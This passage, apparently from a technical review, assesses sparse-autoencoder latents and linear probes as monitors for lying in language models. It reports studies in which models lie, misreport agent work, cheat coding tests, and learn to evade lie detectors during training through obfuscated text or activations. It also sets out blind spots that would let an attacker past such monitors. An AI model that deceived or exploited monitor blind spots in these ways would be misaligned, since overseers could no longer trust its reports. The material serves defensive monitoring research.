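After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being, partly because other groups had reported disappointing results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. The probing experiment alone would not have been enough. The team still wanted to use SAEs to investigate data and unexplained behaviour. In this project, a latent for question marks had separated the two classes well, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, so the linear probe probably benefited from the SAE too. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 in December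 2025.

### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared latents and activations on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Their latent classifiers used 16 or 128 latents.

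The researchers tested whether latents would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from the five activation methods and then from those five plus latent classifiers. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent classifier on 14 tasks when it was an option, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the activation methods alone.

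The researchers had expected this, because a linear probe is easy to train on good data. They therefore tested four harder conditions:

- Few training examples, in some cases only two
- Unequal classes, with as few as 5 percent of examples in one class
- Wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- Test text that differed from the training text, on eight tasks

Examples of deception are scarce, rare and hard to label, so these conditions matter for a deception monitor. On average, latents did no better than activations in any of them, and linear probes on activations generally did better on the changed text.

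One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Latent 122774 detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. As with the latent for false financial statements, a classifier trained only on English examples could not have learned to use a separate latent for the French phrase, even if the dictionary had one.

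In another task, telling human text from ChatGPT's, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82. It mostly responded to punctuation, which worked because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended with a period more often. The linear probe on activations had learned the same shortcut, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem.

Latents did have an advantage on a grammar dataset in which about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong. A single latent for ungrammatical text did much better than the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, though the two did about equally well overall. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so wrong labels can't distort them. This could be useful for detecting deception, where people may disagree about whether a statement is a lie.

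The choice of baseline also matters, because much of the latent classifiers' apparent advantage came from using more of the text. When both methods used the last token, latent classifiers beat the activation methods only 2.2 percent of the time. This rose to 19.6 percent when the latent classifiers could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers also gave the activation methods a way to combine tokens.

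Latent classifiers improved as they used more latents and as the SAE's L0 increased, while width hardly mattered. Newer SAE designs were not significantly better than older ones.

### Lies

*Beyond Liars' Bench*, published in July 2026, makes the same comparison for lies. It trains classifiers on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tests them on four other kinds of lie. It uses Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with about 131,000 latents, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

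| What the model lied about | AUROC, activations | AUROC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Knowing how to do a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Averaged across the study's seven detection methods, the AUROC with latents was within 0.04 of the AUROC with activations for every kind of lie. For three of the four kinds, the two were this close mainly because neither did much better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. On the last kind, both did worse than chance, so lies tended to get lower scores than honest answers.

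Recall differed more. For lies about knowing how to do a hazardous task, it fell from 32 percent with activations to 13 percent with latents. The study doesn't report false-positive rates, so the latent classifier may simply have given lower scores to both lies and honest answers.

A better test of what the SAE preserves is to train and test a classifier on the same kind of lie. The researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and used the activation at the last token. With activations and latents respectively, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.92 for lies about being human or an AI, 0.77 and 0.78 for lies about the user's gender, 0.79 and 0.76 for hazardous tasks, and 0.61 and 0.61 for hazardous questions. So at this layer, the SAE preserved nearly all the information that a linear classifier could use when trained on the right kind of lie.

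The paper gives only weak evidence for its claim that the two hazardous settings are an exception, in which latents improved some scores. On hazardous questions, two of the seven methods gained 0.01 in AUROC. On hazardous tasks, all seven had a lower AUROC with latents. One method's recall on these tasks rose from 20 to 36 percent, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably flagging more answers of every kind.

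Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than latent classifiers did.

### Topics and personal data

Latents do better at classifying topics. In November 2026, Mallagundla and Patel reported results for three kinds of small neural network that assigned each token one of seven topics. They trained the networks on 7,000 synthetic conversations and tested them on 1,500 more. Each network received either 1,500 selected latents or the full activations from the same ten layers.

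On Gemma 3 4B, a recurrent network had an F1 score of 96.4 with latents and 96.3 with activations. A transformer scored 95.0 with latents and 94.9 with activations. Only a convolutional network did clearly worse with latents, scoring 95.5 instead of 97.5. The networks that used latents were also smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters instead of 7.6 to 20.7 million. These results depended on using topic labels to choose the latents.

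Mallagundla and Patel also point to the personal-data monitor that Goodfire built for Rakuten. Its latent classifiers were trained on synthetic messages and transferred to real ones better than other probing methods did, so latents don't always do worse on unfamiliar text. But a lie may not leave clear signs in the text, as topics and personal data do.

### Detection from safe examples only

Latents might be more useful when nobody has examples of the behaviour to be detected. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) modelled safe responses and flagged responses that differed from them. For each of six models, they trained an SAE on about 206,000 safe responses and grouped the responses by their latent values into 50 to 200 clusters. The simpler of their two methods finds the cluster nearest to a new response and measures the response's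 distance from the cluster's centre, using only the latents most often active on safe text. The other method trains a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster and measures the reconstruction error instead.

The tests covered harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks, but not deception. On the five larger models, the simpler method had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples. The difference was much larger at a usable threshold. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the simpler method detected 26 to 68 percent of unsafe cases, while the probe detected 91 to 96 percent.

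The choice of method mattered more than the choice between latents and activations. Using latents raised one existing method's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. But two standard statistical methods reached 0.893 and 0.903 using activations, and the two new latent methods reached 0.904 and 0.909.

With a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar safe responses, the simpler method wrongly flagged 12 to 92 percent of examples from two unfamiliar harmless datasets. Chen and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the scores in each cluster, using labels for 1 percent of the unsafe examples and 1 percent of the new harmless ones. The share flagged then fell to at most 4.1 percent, and AUROC rose above 0.96 on all six models. However, 1 percent of their unsafe examples is about 3,100 cases, and most developers are likely to have far fewer examples of unprompted lies.

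The simpler method can also miss rare behaviour because it measures distance only on latents that are common in safe text. It would ignore a latent that was active only when the model lied. It could detect the lie only if the lie also changed the values of the common latents or moved the response to a different cluster.

### Small average losses and weak single latents

Latent classifiers are often nearly as accurate as linear probes, and on familiar text those with 100 or more latents usually don't do much worse. This is evidence against a large average loss from SAEs, because such classifiers should usually do much worse than probes if the dictionary failed to capture most of a concept.

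Single latents do worse, as expected from absorption and splitting. Both faults leave parts of a concept in other latents, so adding those latents should help, and it did in the experiments on harmful intent and on the 113 tasks. The improvement doesn't prove that either fault was responsible, since a concept such as harmful intent might need several latents because the model represents it as several concepts.

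Using latents instead of activations reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar harmful prompts but much more on new ones, and the "living room" latent failed when the language changed. The Rakuten result is a counterexample, though for a simpler target. Results on unfamiliar text are more relevant to a deception monitor, because it will face lies that differ from its training examples, but these results are also fewer and less consistent.

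### How an average can hide a blind spot

The loss can be large for one target even if it is small for most. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that detects code that cheats by passing the visible tests while failing hidden ones. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26 percent of the probe's margin, and the other 74 percent was in the reconstruction error. A new classifier trained on the latents might recover some of this loss.

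A loss of accuracy can also be confined to one category within a task. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into responses, the overall F1 scores of their latent-based detectors fell by at most 3.6 points. But for one detector, the share of "general news" labels that were correct fell from 84 to 61 percent, while the share for each of the other six topics changed by one or two points.

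AUROC can hide such losses because it is an average over the true cases. Let $q_i$ be the share of lies that are of kind $i$, and let $\text{AUROC}_i$ compare only those lies with the honest responses. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i q_i\,\text{AUROC}_i$$

Suppose a linear probe ranks every lie above every honest response, so its AUROC is 1. A latent classifier does the same, except that it can't distinguish false financial statements from honest responses. If these statements make up 1 percent of the lies, its AUROC is

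$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$$

The latent classifier is useless for one kind of lie, yet its score is only 0.005 lower.

By the same calculation, the loss of 0.048 in Google DeepMind's test could come from a classifier that did no better than chance on about a tenth of the harmful prompts and was perfect on the rest. It could equally come from slightly worse scores on all the harmful prompts. The published average fits both, but only the first case would give an attacker a reliable way past the monitor.

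Gao's finding that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases also holds for deception. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested linear probes on AI agents that misreported their work to users. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8 percent of deceptive cases at a 2 percent false-positive rate, and 18.9 percent at a 1 percent rate. Two detectors with nearly the same AUROC could therefore catch very different numbers of lies, and the lies that one of them misses could all be of the same kind.

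## Training models against detectors, and detectors against evasion

When a detector only observes a model, its blind spots matter only if the model's lies happen to fall into them. But if a developer uses the detector's output to train the model, training can push the lies into those blind spots. A developer can instead train the detector on cases it gets wrong, which may shrink the blind spots.

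Developers already use internal signals in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when probes on its activations indicate that its claims are correct, and *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE to guide how reinforcement learning assigns credit within a response.

### A penalty on chosen latents

Suppose a developer chooses a set $W$ of latents tied to deception and adds their values to the training loss:

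$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j \in W} z_j$$

The penalty depends on the activation only through the encoder weights of those latents. The weight vectors of 20 latents span at most 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so changing the activation in a direction perpendicular to all 20 vectors doesn't affect the penalty.

SAE faults make this worse, because some of the concept may be outside the chosen latents from the start. Under full absorption, the deception latent doesn't fire on a false financial statement, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, even though the activation contains the deception direction at full strength. The penalty also misses content in the reconstruction error and in latents the developer didn't choose. A penalty on a linear probe covers only one direction, but if that is the concept's own direction, the penalty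 applies to the absorbed cases too.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a penalty of this kind on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated prompts. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training to find latents that had changed, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the retrained one. They then repeated the training, penalizing any of these latents that went further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

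Without the penalty, the misalignment rate on unrelated prompts was 40 percent. A strong penalty reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, a weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent and raised incoherence by only 2.7 percentage points. Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, so the reduction depended on which latents were penalised.

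The misalignment returned with longer training, and one penalised model had a misalignment rate of about 32 percent after two passes through the data. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this, but replacing that layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment completely. The harmful content therefore seems to have been in the penalised layer, outside the 20 latents. A new search found other latents there that could steer the model, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The experiment did not test deception, and it can't show whether the original latents had missed the harmful content from the start or whether training had moved it.

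### Preference learning with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained models with a detector for deception itself. They built DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information the model has been given. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The assistant's instructions include a log entry about recommending unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer says that nothing has happened.

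They compared two detectors based on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One was a linear probe at the last token of the answer. The other was a latent classifier. To build it, they searched the latents' automatic labels for words such as "lie" and "deceit", which gave 1,598 latents. They then trained a logistic regression on each latent's maximum, minimum and mean activation over the answer.

With 3,250 labelled examples, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 and the latent classifier 0.903. Given one lie and one truthful answer, the latent classifier would therefore misrank them about 14 times as often as the probe. The probe was also much better with 300 examples, although the researchers had thought preselected latents might help when labels were scarce. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, latents and activations gave nearly equal scores when the training and test lies were of the same kind, so the keyword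 search may explain much of the latent classifier's shortfall here.

The main training experiments used the probe. It caught about half of the lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, but catching more than 99 percent required a false-positive rate above 10 percent.

The probe affected training only through the choice of preferred answers. Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap labellers, who tend to prefer the deceptive answer, and expensive ones, who recognise lies but check only the answers that the probe flags. A truthful answer had a reward of 1, a missed lie 2 and a caught lie −1. The probability that the lie was the preferred answer was

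$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{1}}$$

This gives 73 percent for a missed lie and 12 percent for a caught lie, although the paper reports about 5 percent for the latter.

The researchers then trained models on these preferences using either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO trains the model directly on the fixed pairs of answers. For GRPO, the researchers first trained a reward model to predict the preferences. The language model then wrote several answers to each question, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows three of the resulting models, each tested on 100 questions.

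| Training method | Probe's recall during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85 percent of answers when the probe's recall fell below about 70 percent. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent at realistic levels of recall.

A short calculation suggests that the GRPO models learned which lies the probe missed. If a detector with recall $t$ missed lies at random, the average reward for a lie would be

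$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

This exceeds the reward of 1 for the truth only if $t$ is below one third. At a recall of 57 percent, a lie would earn 0.29 on average, so the model should have learned to be honest. Yet it lied 93 percent of the time, presumably because it had found a kind of lie that nearly always earned the full reward of 2. A model trained with DPO doesn't generate its own answers during training, so it has fewer chances to find such lies. The calculation is approximate because GRPO used rewards predicted by a learned model.

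*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* supports this explanation. It compares real monitors with simulated ones that make random errors. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy matched or outperformed real probes and language-model judges that were at least as accurate. Absorption causes systematic errors. If an SAE-based monitor caught 80 percent of lies and missed only false financial statements, every false financial statement would earn the full reward.

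The results also depended on how far the model could move from its starting point. GRPO penalizes differences between the trained model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. At a recall of about 70 percent, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ increased. For $\beta$ below 0.05 at this recall, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90 percent, $\beta$ made much less difference.

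Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90 percent, training on fixed answers, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and a separate detector that isn't used for labelling. Their probe reached a recall of about 91 percent with a threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate. If the latent classifier's scores for lies and truths were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC of 0.903 would imply a false-positive rate of about 29 percent at a recall of 90 percent. Using the latent classifier in training would therefore be much riskier or much more expensive.

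Even the model that lied 93 percent of the time was still detectable. Its lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms. If a monitor watches a single SAE latent, lowering the threshold would not catch lies that leave that latent inactive.

The researchers calculated these scores from the original model's activations, so the trained model could affect them only by changing its answers. A deployed monitor would normally read the trained model's own activations, which training can also change.

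### Four outcomes in a coding task

FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave did this work, studied changes in both text and activations in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). A model received rewards for programs that passed a set of tests, and it could cheat by writing the expected results directly into the program. The detectors were linear probes for deception, so the study did not test SAE latents. Training could end in four ways:

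| Outcome | What the model does | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Doesn't cheat | Stays below the threshold |
| Blatant deception | Cheats | Raises an alarm |
| Obfuscated policy | Cheats and writes text that the probe does not flag, usually with a justification | Stays below the threshold |
| Obfuscated activations | Cheats, and its activations have changed so that the probe no longer works | Stays below the threshold |

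Models became honest when the penalties for triggering the probe and for moving away from the original model were both strong enough. The activations also drifted during reinforcement learning without any probe penalty, and this drift alone could weaken the probes. The study concludes that the probe penalty encourages changes in the text, while changes in the activations come from ordinary drift.

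The way reinforcement learning uses the penalty makes this plausible. If $r$ is the reward for a response $y$, $s$ is the probe's score and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response, the usual update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \lambda s)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The update uses the score only as a number. It makes low-scoring responses more likely, but it doesn't calculate how changing the activations would lower the score of the same response. In *BLOCK-EM*, by contrast, the penalty's gradient passes through the SAE's encoder.

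*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* disagrees with part of this conclusion. In its coding task, an ordinary reward penalty was enough to move the model's activations away from the probe. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented this, but the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start.

An SAE takes the same activations as input, so drift could also affect its latents. A justification in the text could change which latents are active too. It is unknown how often either would keep a deception latent from activating, because these experiments used probes.

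### Harder examples for the detector

Detectors often learn shortcuts, which a developer can try to remove with better training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried this for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. In the usual training data, such instructions tend to appear at particular points in a conversation and to make the text longer. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

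To remove these shortcuts, the researchers added harmless cases that closely matched the attacks. Some were the same conversations without the injected text, and others had harmless text in the attack's format. They also added attacks written as plain text instead of in that format. The table shows the median share of cases, over six models, that the same kind of classifier flagged before and after these additions.

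| Test case | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, no injection | 59% → 17% | 39% → 6% |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 95% → 11% | 81% → 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 81% → 33% | 58% → 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 97% → 96% | 89% → 58% |

False alarms fell sharply, even on harmless instructions, which were not in the training data. But in new applications, the improved classifier missed 42 percent of plain-text attacks, up from 11 percent. The threshold explains part of the increase. When the researchers set it using normal traffic from the training applications, the improved classifier caught 82 percent of the successful attacks in new applications instead of 69 percent.

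A deception detector would need similar pairs, such as a lie and an honest answer to the same question, along with honest text about deception. These examples would help it distinguish lying from discussing deception. They would help less with a monitor that uses a single latent, because the developer can only change its threshold or choose another latent. Training can adjust a latent classifier's weights, but only for the latents it receives as input.

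Training examples also have to cover different kinds of lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes performed almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on, but many failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. *Telling FIBS* (2026) points to evidence that models may represent different forms of deception along different directions, and suggests using more varied data and more flexible probes. Neither remedy guarantees that a detector will catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

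A developer can also train the SAE itself on paraphrases, as Huang and colleagues did, though this helped little or not at all in the larger models they tested.

### Combined and held-out detectors

Two detectors can each catch lies that the other misses if they use different parts of the activation. For example, a linear probe on the complete activation could catch a lie whose signal is in the reconstruction error, where a latent classifier would miss it. Suppose each detector catches 80 percent of lies, and an alarm from either one counts. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96 percent of lies, but if they miss the same lies, they still catch only 80 percent. The combination also raises every false alarm that either one raises.

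*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) reports that four combined detectors averaged 89.8 percent accuracy on models trained to avoid detection. However, they were detecting hidden triggered behaviours, mainly from attention patterns, rather than deception from SAE latents.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested whether detectors not used in training still worked afterwards. They generated five responses to each prompt, used either a text classifier or probes to choose the most and least toxic, and trained Gemma 3 1B on these pairs with DPO. Before training, 23 percent of its responses to toxic comments were toxic. In the table, "held-out" probes were trained before DPO but not used in it, while "retrained" probes were trained afterwards on the fine-tuned model's activations.

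| Used to choose responses | Toxic responses afterwards | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, training with probes preserved the signal better than training with a text classifier, and ten probes preserved it better than one. The advantage of ten probes mostly disappeared when the researchers added the probe's score directly to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. They ran each experiment only once, and they studied toxicity, which is much easier to recognise in text than deception.

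Keeping a detector out of training does not protect it if it shares the weaknesses of the detector the model trained against. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, the accuracy of a language-model judge fell by 43 percent after a model had trained against it, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Two SAEs might also share weaknesses, so a linear probe would probably be a more independent check on an SAE-based monitor than a second SAE. Even a held-out detector in effect becomes part of the training signal if developers keep adjusting the training until it stops raising alarms.

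### Updating detectors and dictionaries

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes updated after every training step. With fixed probes for harmful content, the probe penalty fell to zero while the models continued to comply with many harmful requests. Updated probes greatly reduced this compliance, but the models often gave disrupted or off-topic answers instead of refusing.

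The results for honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated dishonesty probes and measured how often it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability. New probes fitted after training still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. These probes were both trained and tested on lies told under instruction, so they might miss other kinds.

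One detector in this study resembled a latent classifier. It had a fixed encoder with sparse outputs, and the researchers updated only the weights that combined those outputs. Honesty rose to 0.70 with this detector. However, they had trained the encoder on labelled examples rather than to reconstruct activations, so it may not have the same gaps as an SAE.

Detectors may need updating even if nobody trains against them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that initially gave positive scores to problems whose answers could be derived and negative scores to those whose answers could not. After ten reinforcement learning runs that ended in collapse, the average scores were +22 to +27 for derivable answers and +2 to +13 for the others. The probe still ranked the problems well (AUROC 0.92 to 0.99), but its old cutoff of zero no longer separated them. A new cutoff would largely repair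 this probe. But if a similar shift pushed an SAE latent below its activation threshold, changing the alarm threshold would not help, because the latent would output zero.

Some evidence suggests that SAEs still work well after the model is trained with reinforcement learning. In *SAEPO*, 94.3 to 97.1 percent of the 1,000 most frequently active latents in a small Qwen model were still among the top 1,000 after training on mathematics or code. But a deception latent would probably activate too rarely to be included in this comparison, and a latent can remain frequently active even if what it responds to changes.

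When an SAE no longer fits a model's activations, it can be trained further on the new ones. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* on two models, each trained repeatedly on its own output and compared with a control model trained on real text. The original SAEs reconstructed the activations less and less accurately as the models changed, but training the SAEs further repaired most of the damage. In Pythia-160M, classifiers that used only the best one, two or five latents still performed worse than in the control, while those that used all the latents performed about as well. Gemma 2 2B showed no consistent lasting loss of this kind.

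Reconstruction can recover even when single latents don't. For example, suppose a concept at strength 1 gives one latent a value of 1 and another a value of 0. If the two latents' directions rotate by 45 degrees within the same plane, both values become about 0.71. Together the latents reconstruct the activation just as well, but an alarm that requires either latent to exceed 0.8 doesn't trigger. This example ignores the sparsity penalty, which may favour the original arrangement.

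*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a refitted dictionary by its reconstruction. SAEs trained on a fine-tuned model had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than SAEs trained on the original model, but were far worse at detecting AI-written text. After refitting a dictionary, an operator has to choose the latents, check their labels and set the thresholds again, because the latent with a given index may no longer represent the same concept.

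## Stress tests for blind spots

After choosing latents and setting thresholds, whether for the first time or after refitting a dictionary, an operator still has to find out which lies the monitor misses. Average recall doesn't show this, because most SAE faults can stop a latent from firing on one kind of lie without affecting how it fires on other kinds. The table lists six tests for such gaps, with suggested failure margins.

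| Test | Faults it can reveal | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall for each kind of deception, compared with a linear probe | Absorption, splitting, missing latents, wrong labels | On some kind, the monitor's recall is more than 10 points below the probe's |
| 2. Separate probes on the activation, the reconstruction, the error and the dense latents | Content in a part that the monitor ignores | A probe on an ignored part catches lies that the monitor misses |
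| 3. Paraphrases and typing errors | Latents close to their activation threshold, detectors that read a single token | Recall falls by more than 5 points although the meaning is the same |
| 4. The same cases under other dictionaries | Faults that depend on width, L0 or random seed | The monitor catches a kind of lie with some dictionaries and misses it with others |
| 5. Planted behaviour, with auditors who don't know what it is | Misleading labels, latents that nobody thought to watch | The auditors miss the behaviour or accuse a harmless model |
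| 6. Repetition after every round of training | Drift, learned evasion | Recall on some kind falls by more than chance would explain |

### Recall by kind of deception

For the first test, the operator collects lies and sorts them by topic, motive, language and the task the model was doing. Each lie needs an honest counterpart on the same subject. The operator then sets the monitor and a linear probe to the same false-positive rate and compares their recall on each kind of lie.

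If the probe catches a kind of lie that the monitor misses, the activation contains a usable signal, and the fault is in the SAE or in the choice of latents. It helps to train the probe twice, with and without examples of that kind of lie, because real lies may not resemble any of the training examples.

Results on familiar lies are a poor guide to results on unfamiliar ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the access, data and probe size available to an auditor detecting lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For familiar kinds of lie, the crucial step was getting access to one hidden layer. For kinds absent from the probe's training data, a larger probe helped, but access to more layers did not always help. They also note that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially those that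 the transcript alone doesn't reveal. Stress tests should therefore include cases where the evidence is outside the transcript, such as an agent claiming to have checked a file it never opened.

The number of cases needed depends on how low a miss rate the operator wants to establish. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

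$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No misses in 300 cases therefore bounds the miss rate at about 1 percent. This is Gao's formula for false alarms, applied to misses.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases per category, with no misses | Cases for 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | about 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 60,000 |

A single miss in 300 cases raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent. Each bound holds only for its own category. To be 95 percent confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the operator would need about 600 cases per category, or 12,000 in total.

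Five topics and four motives give 20 combinations. Adding three languages raises that to 60, which would take 18,000 cases at 300 per combination. Testing each factor separately takes fewer cases but could miss a latent that fails to activate only on, for example, false financial statements in French.

The cases also have to be independent, so adding paraphrases doesn't make up for having too few cases. If an operator rewrites each of ten lies 30 times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than ten would, and ten cases without a miss only put an upper bound of 26 percent on the miss rate.

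Finding a blind spot takes far fewer cases than ruling one out. A monitor with a recall of 80 percent would miss five independent lies in a row about once in 3,000 tries, so five misses out of five are strong evidence of a problem. An operator could start with five lies of each kind and focus the remaining effort on the kinds where the monitor looks weak.

Adding more samples to a stress test doesn't help with a kind of deception that nobody thought to include. A model may also represent unprompted lies differently from lies it is instructed to tell.

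### Locating the loss

In the second test, the operator looks for where the signal went. They run the complete SAE, including the decoder, and train four linear probes on the same labelled examples. One probe reads the activation, one the reconstruction, one the reconstruction error and one the values of the dense latents.

In this invented example, a company's AI agent writes reviews, answers customers, prepares accounts and runs software tasks. The company's monitor tracks a single latent labelled "deception". The operator collects 300 lies of each of four kinds and sets every detector to flag 1 percent of honest cases. The table shows each detector's recall.

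| Kind of lie | Deception latent | Probe on activation | Probe on reconstruction | Probe on error | Probe on dense latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake product reviews | 91% | 95% | 94% | 21% | 8% |
| Invented excuses | 88% | 94% | 92% | 24% | 11% |
| False financial statements | 4% | 93% | 91% | 19% | 9% |
| Misreported agent work | 6% | 90% | 14% | 84% | 7% |

If reviews and excuses each made up 45 percent of the lies in a collection, and the other two kinds each made up 5 percent, the latent's overall recall would still be 81 percent.

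The deception latent almost never fires on false financial statements or misreported work, but for different reasons. On financial statements, the probe on the reconstruction does nearly as well as the probe on the activation, so the SAE has encoded the signal, and it must be in latents that the monitor doesn't watch. Absorption is the most likely explanation, because the deception latent fires on two other kinds of lie that are quite different from each other, and so seems to be a general latent that misses false financial statements.

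To confirm this, the operator can look for a latent that activates on false financial statements but not on true ones, and check whether its decoder direction has a component along the deception direction. Subtracting that component from the reconstruction should make the activation probe's score drop sharply. If it doesn't, the probe on the reconstruction may be detecting some other difference between the true and false statements.

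On misreported work, probe recall falls from 90 percent on the activation to 14 percent on the reconstruction, while a probe on the reconstruction error reaches 84 percent. The dictionary apparently has no suitable direction for this kind of lie, so choosing different latents would probably not help much, though a nonlinear classifier might recover some of the signal. The remedies are to run a probe on the activation alongside the monitor or to train the SAE further on agent transcripts. For the financial statements, adding the absorbing latent to the monitor might be enough.

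The probe on the dense latents had low recall on all four kinds of misreported work, so dense latents are unlikely to explain either failure in this example. If the probe had caught most of the misreported work, the operator would have examined those latents first.

A probe on the error could also detect the file paths and program output in agent transcripts instead of the lie, if the SAE reconstructs them badly and they are more common in the dishonest transcripts. The honest transcripts therefore need the same formats. The operator can check further by applying the activation probe's weights to the reconstruction and the error separately, which splits the probe's score exactly into the part from each.

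This test can't find a signal in a layer or at a token that no probe reads. Linear probes can also miss a signal that only a nonlinear classifier could use.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

For the third test, a language model rewords each lie and its honest counterpart, and a person checks a sample to confirm that the meaning is the same. The operator then runs the original and reworded versions through the monitored model and counts the alarms that disappear after rewording. The sensitivity test from Tian and colleagues is a useful addition for checking a single latent.

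Even small typing errors can matter. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using examples from 29 public datasets. It added typing errors typical of hurried writing, such as hitting a neighbouring key, capitalising the wrong letter or ending a question with a period. The altered messages had an average of 3.3 changed characters, mostly near the end.

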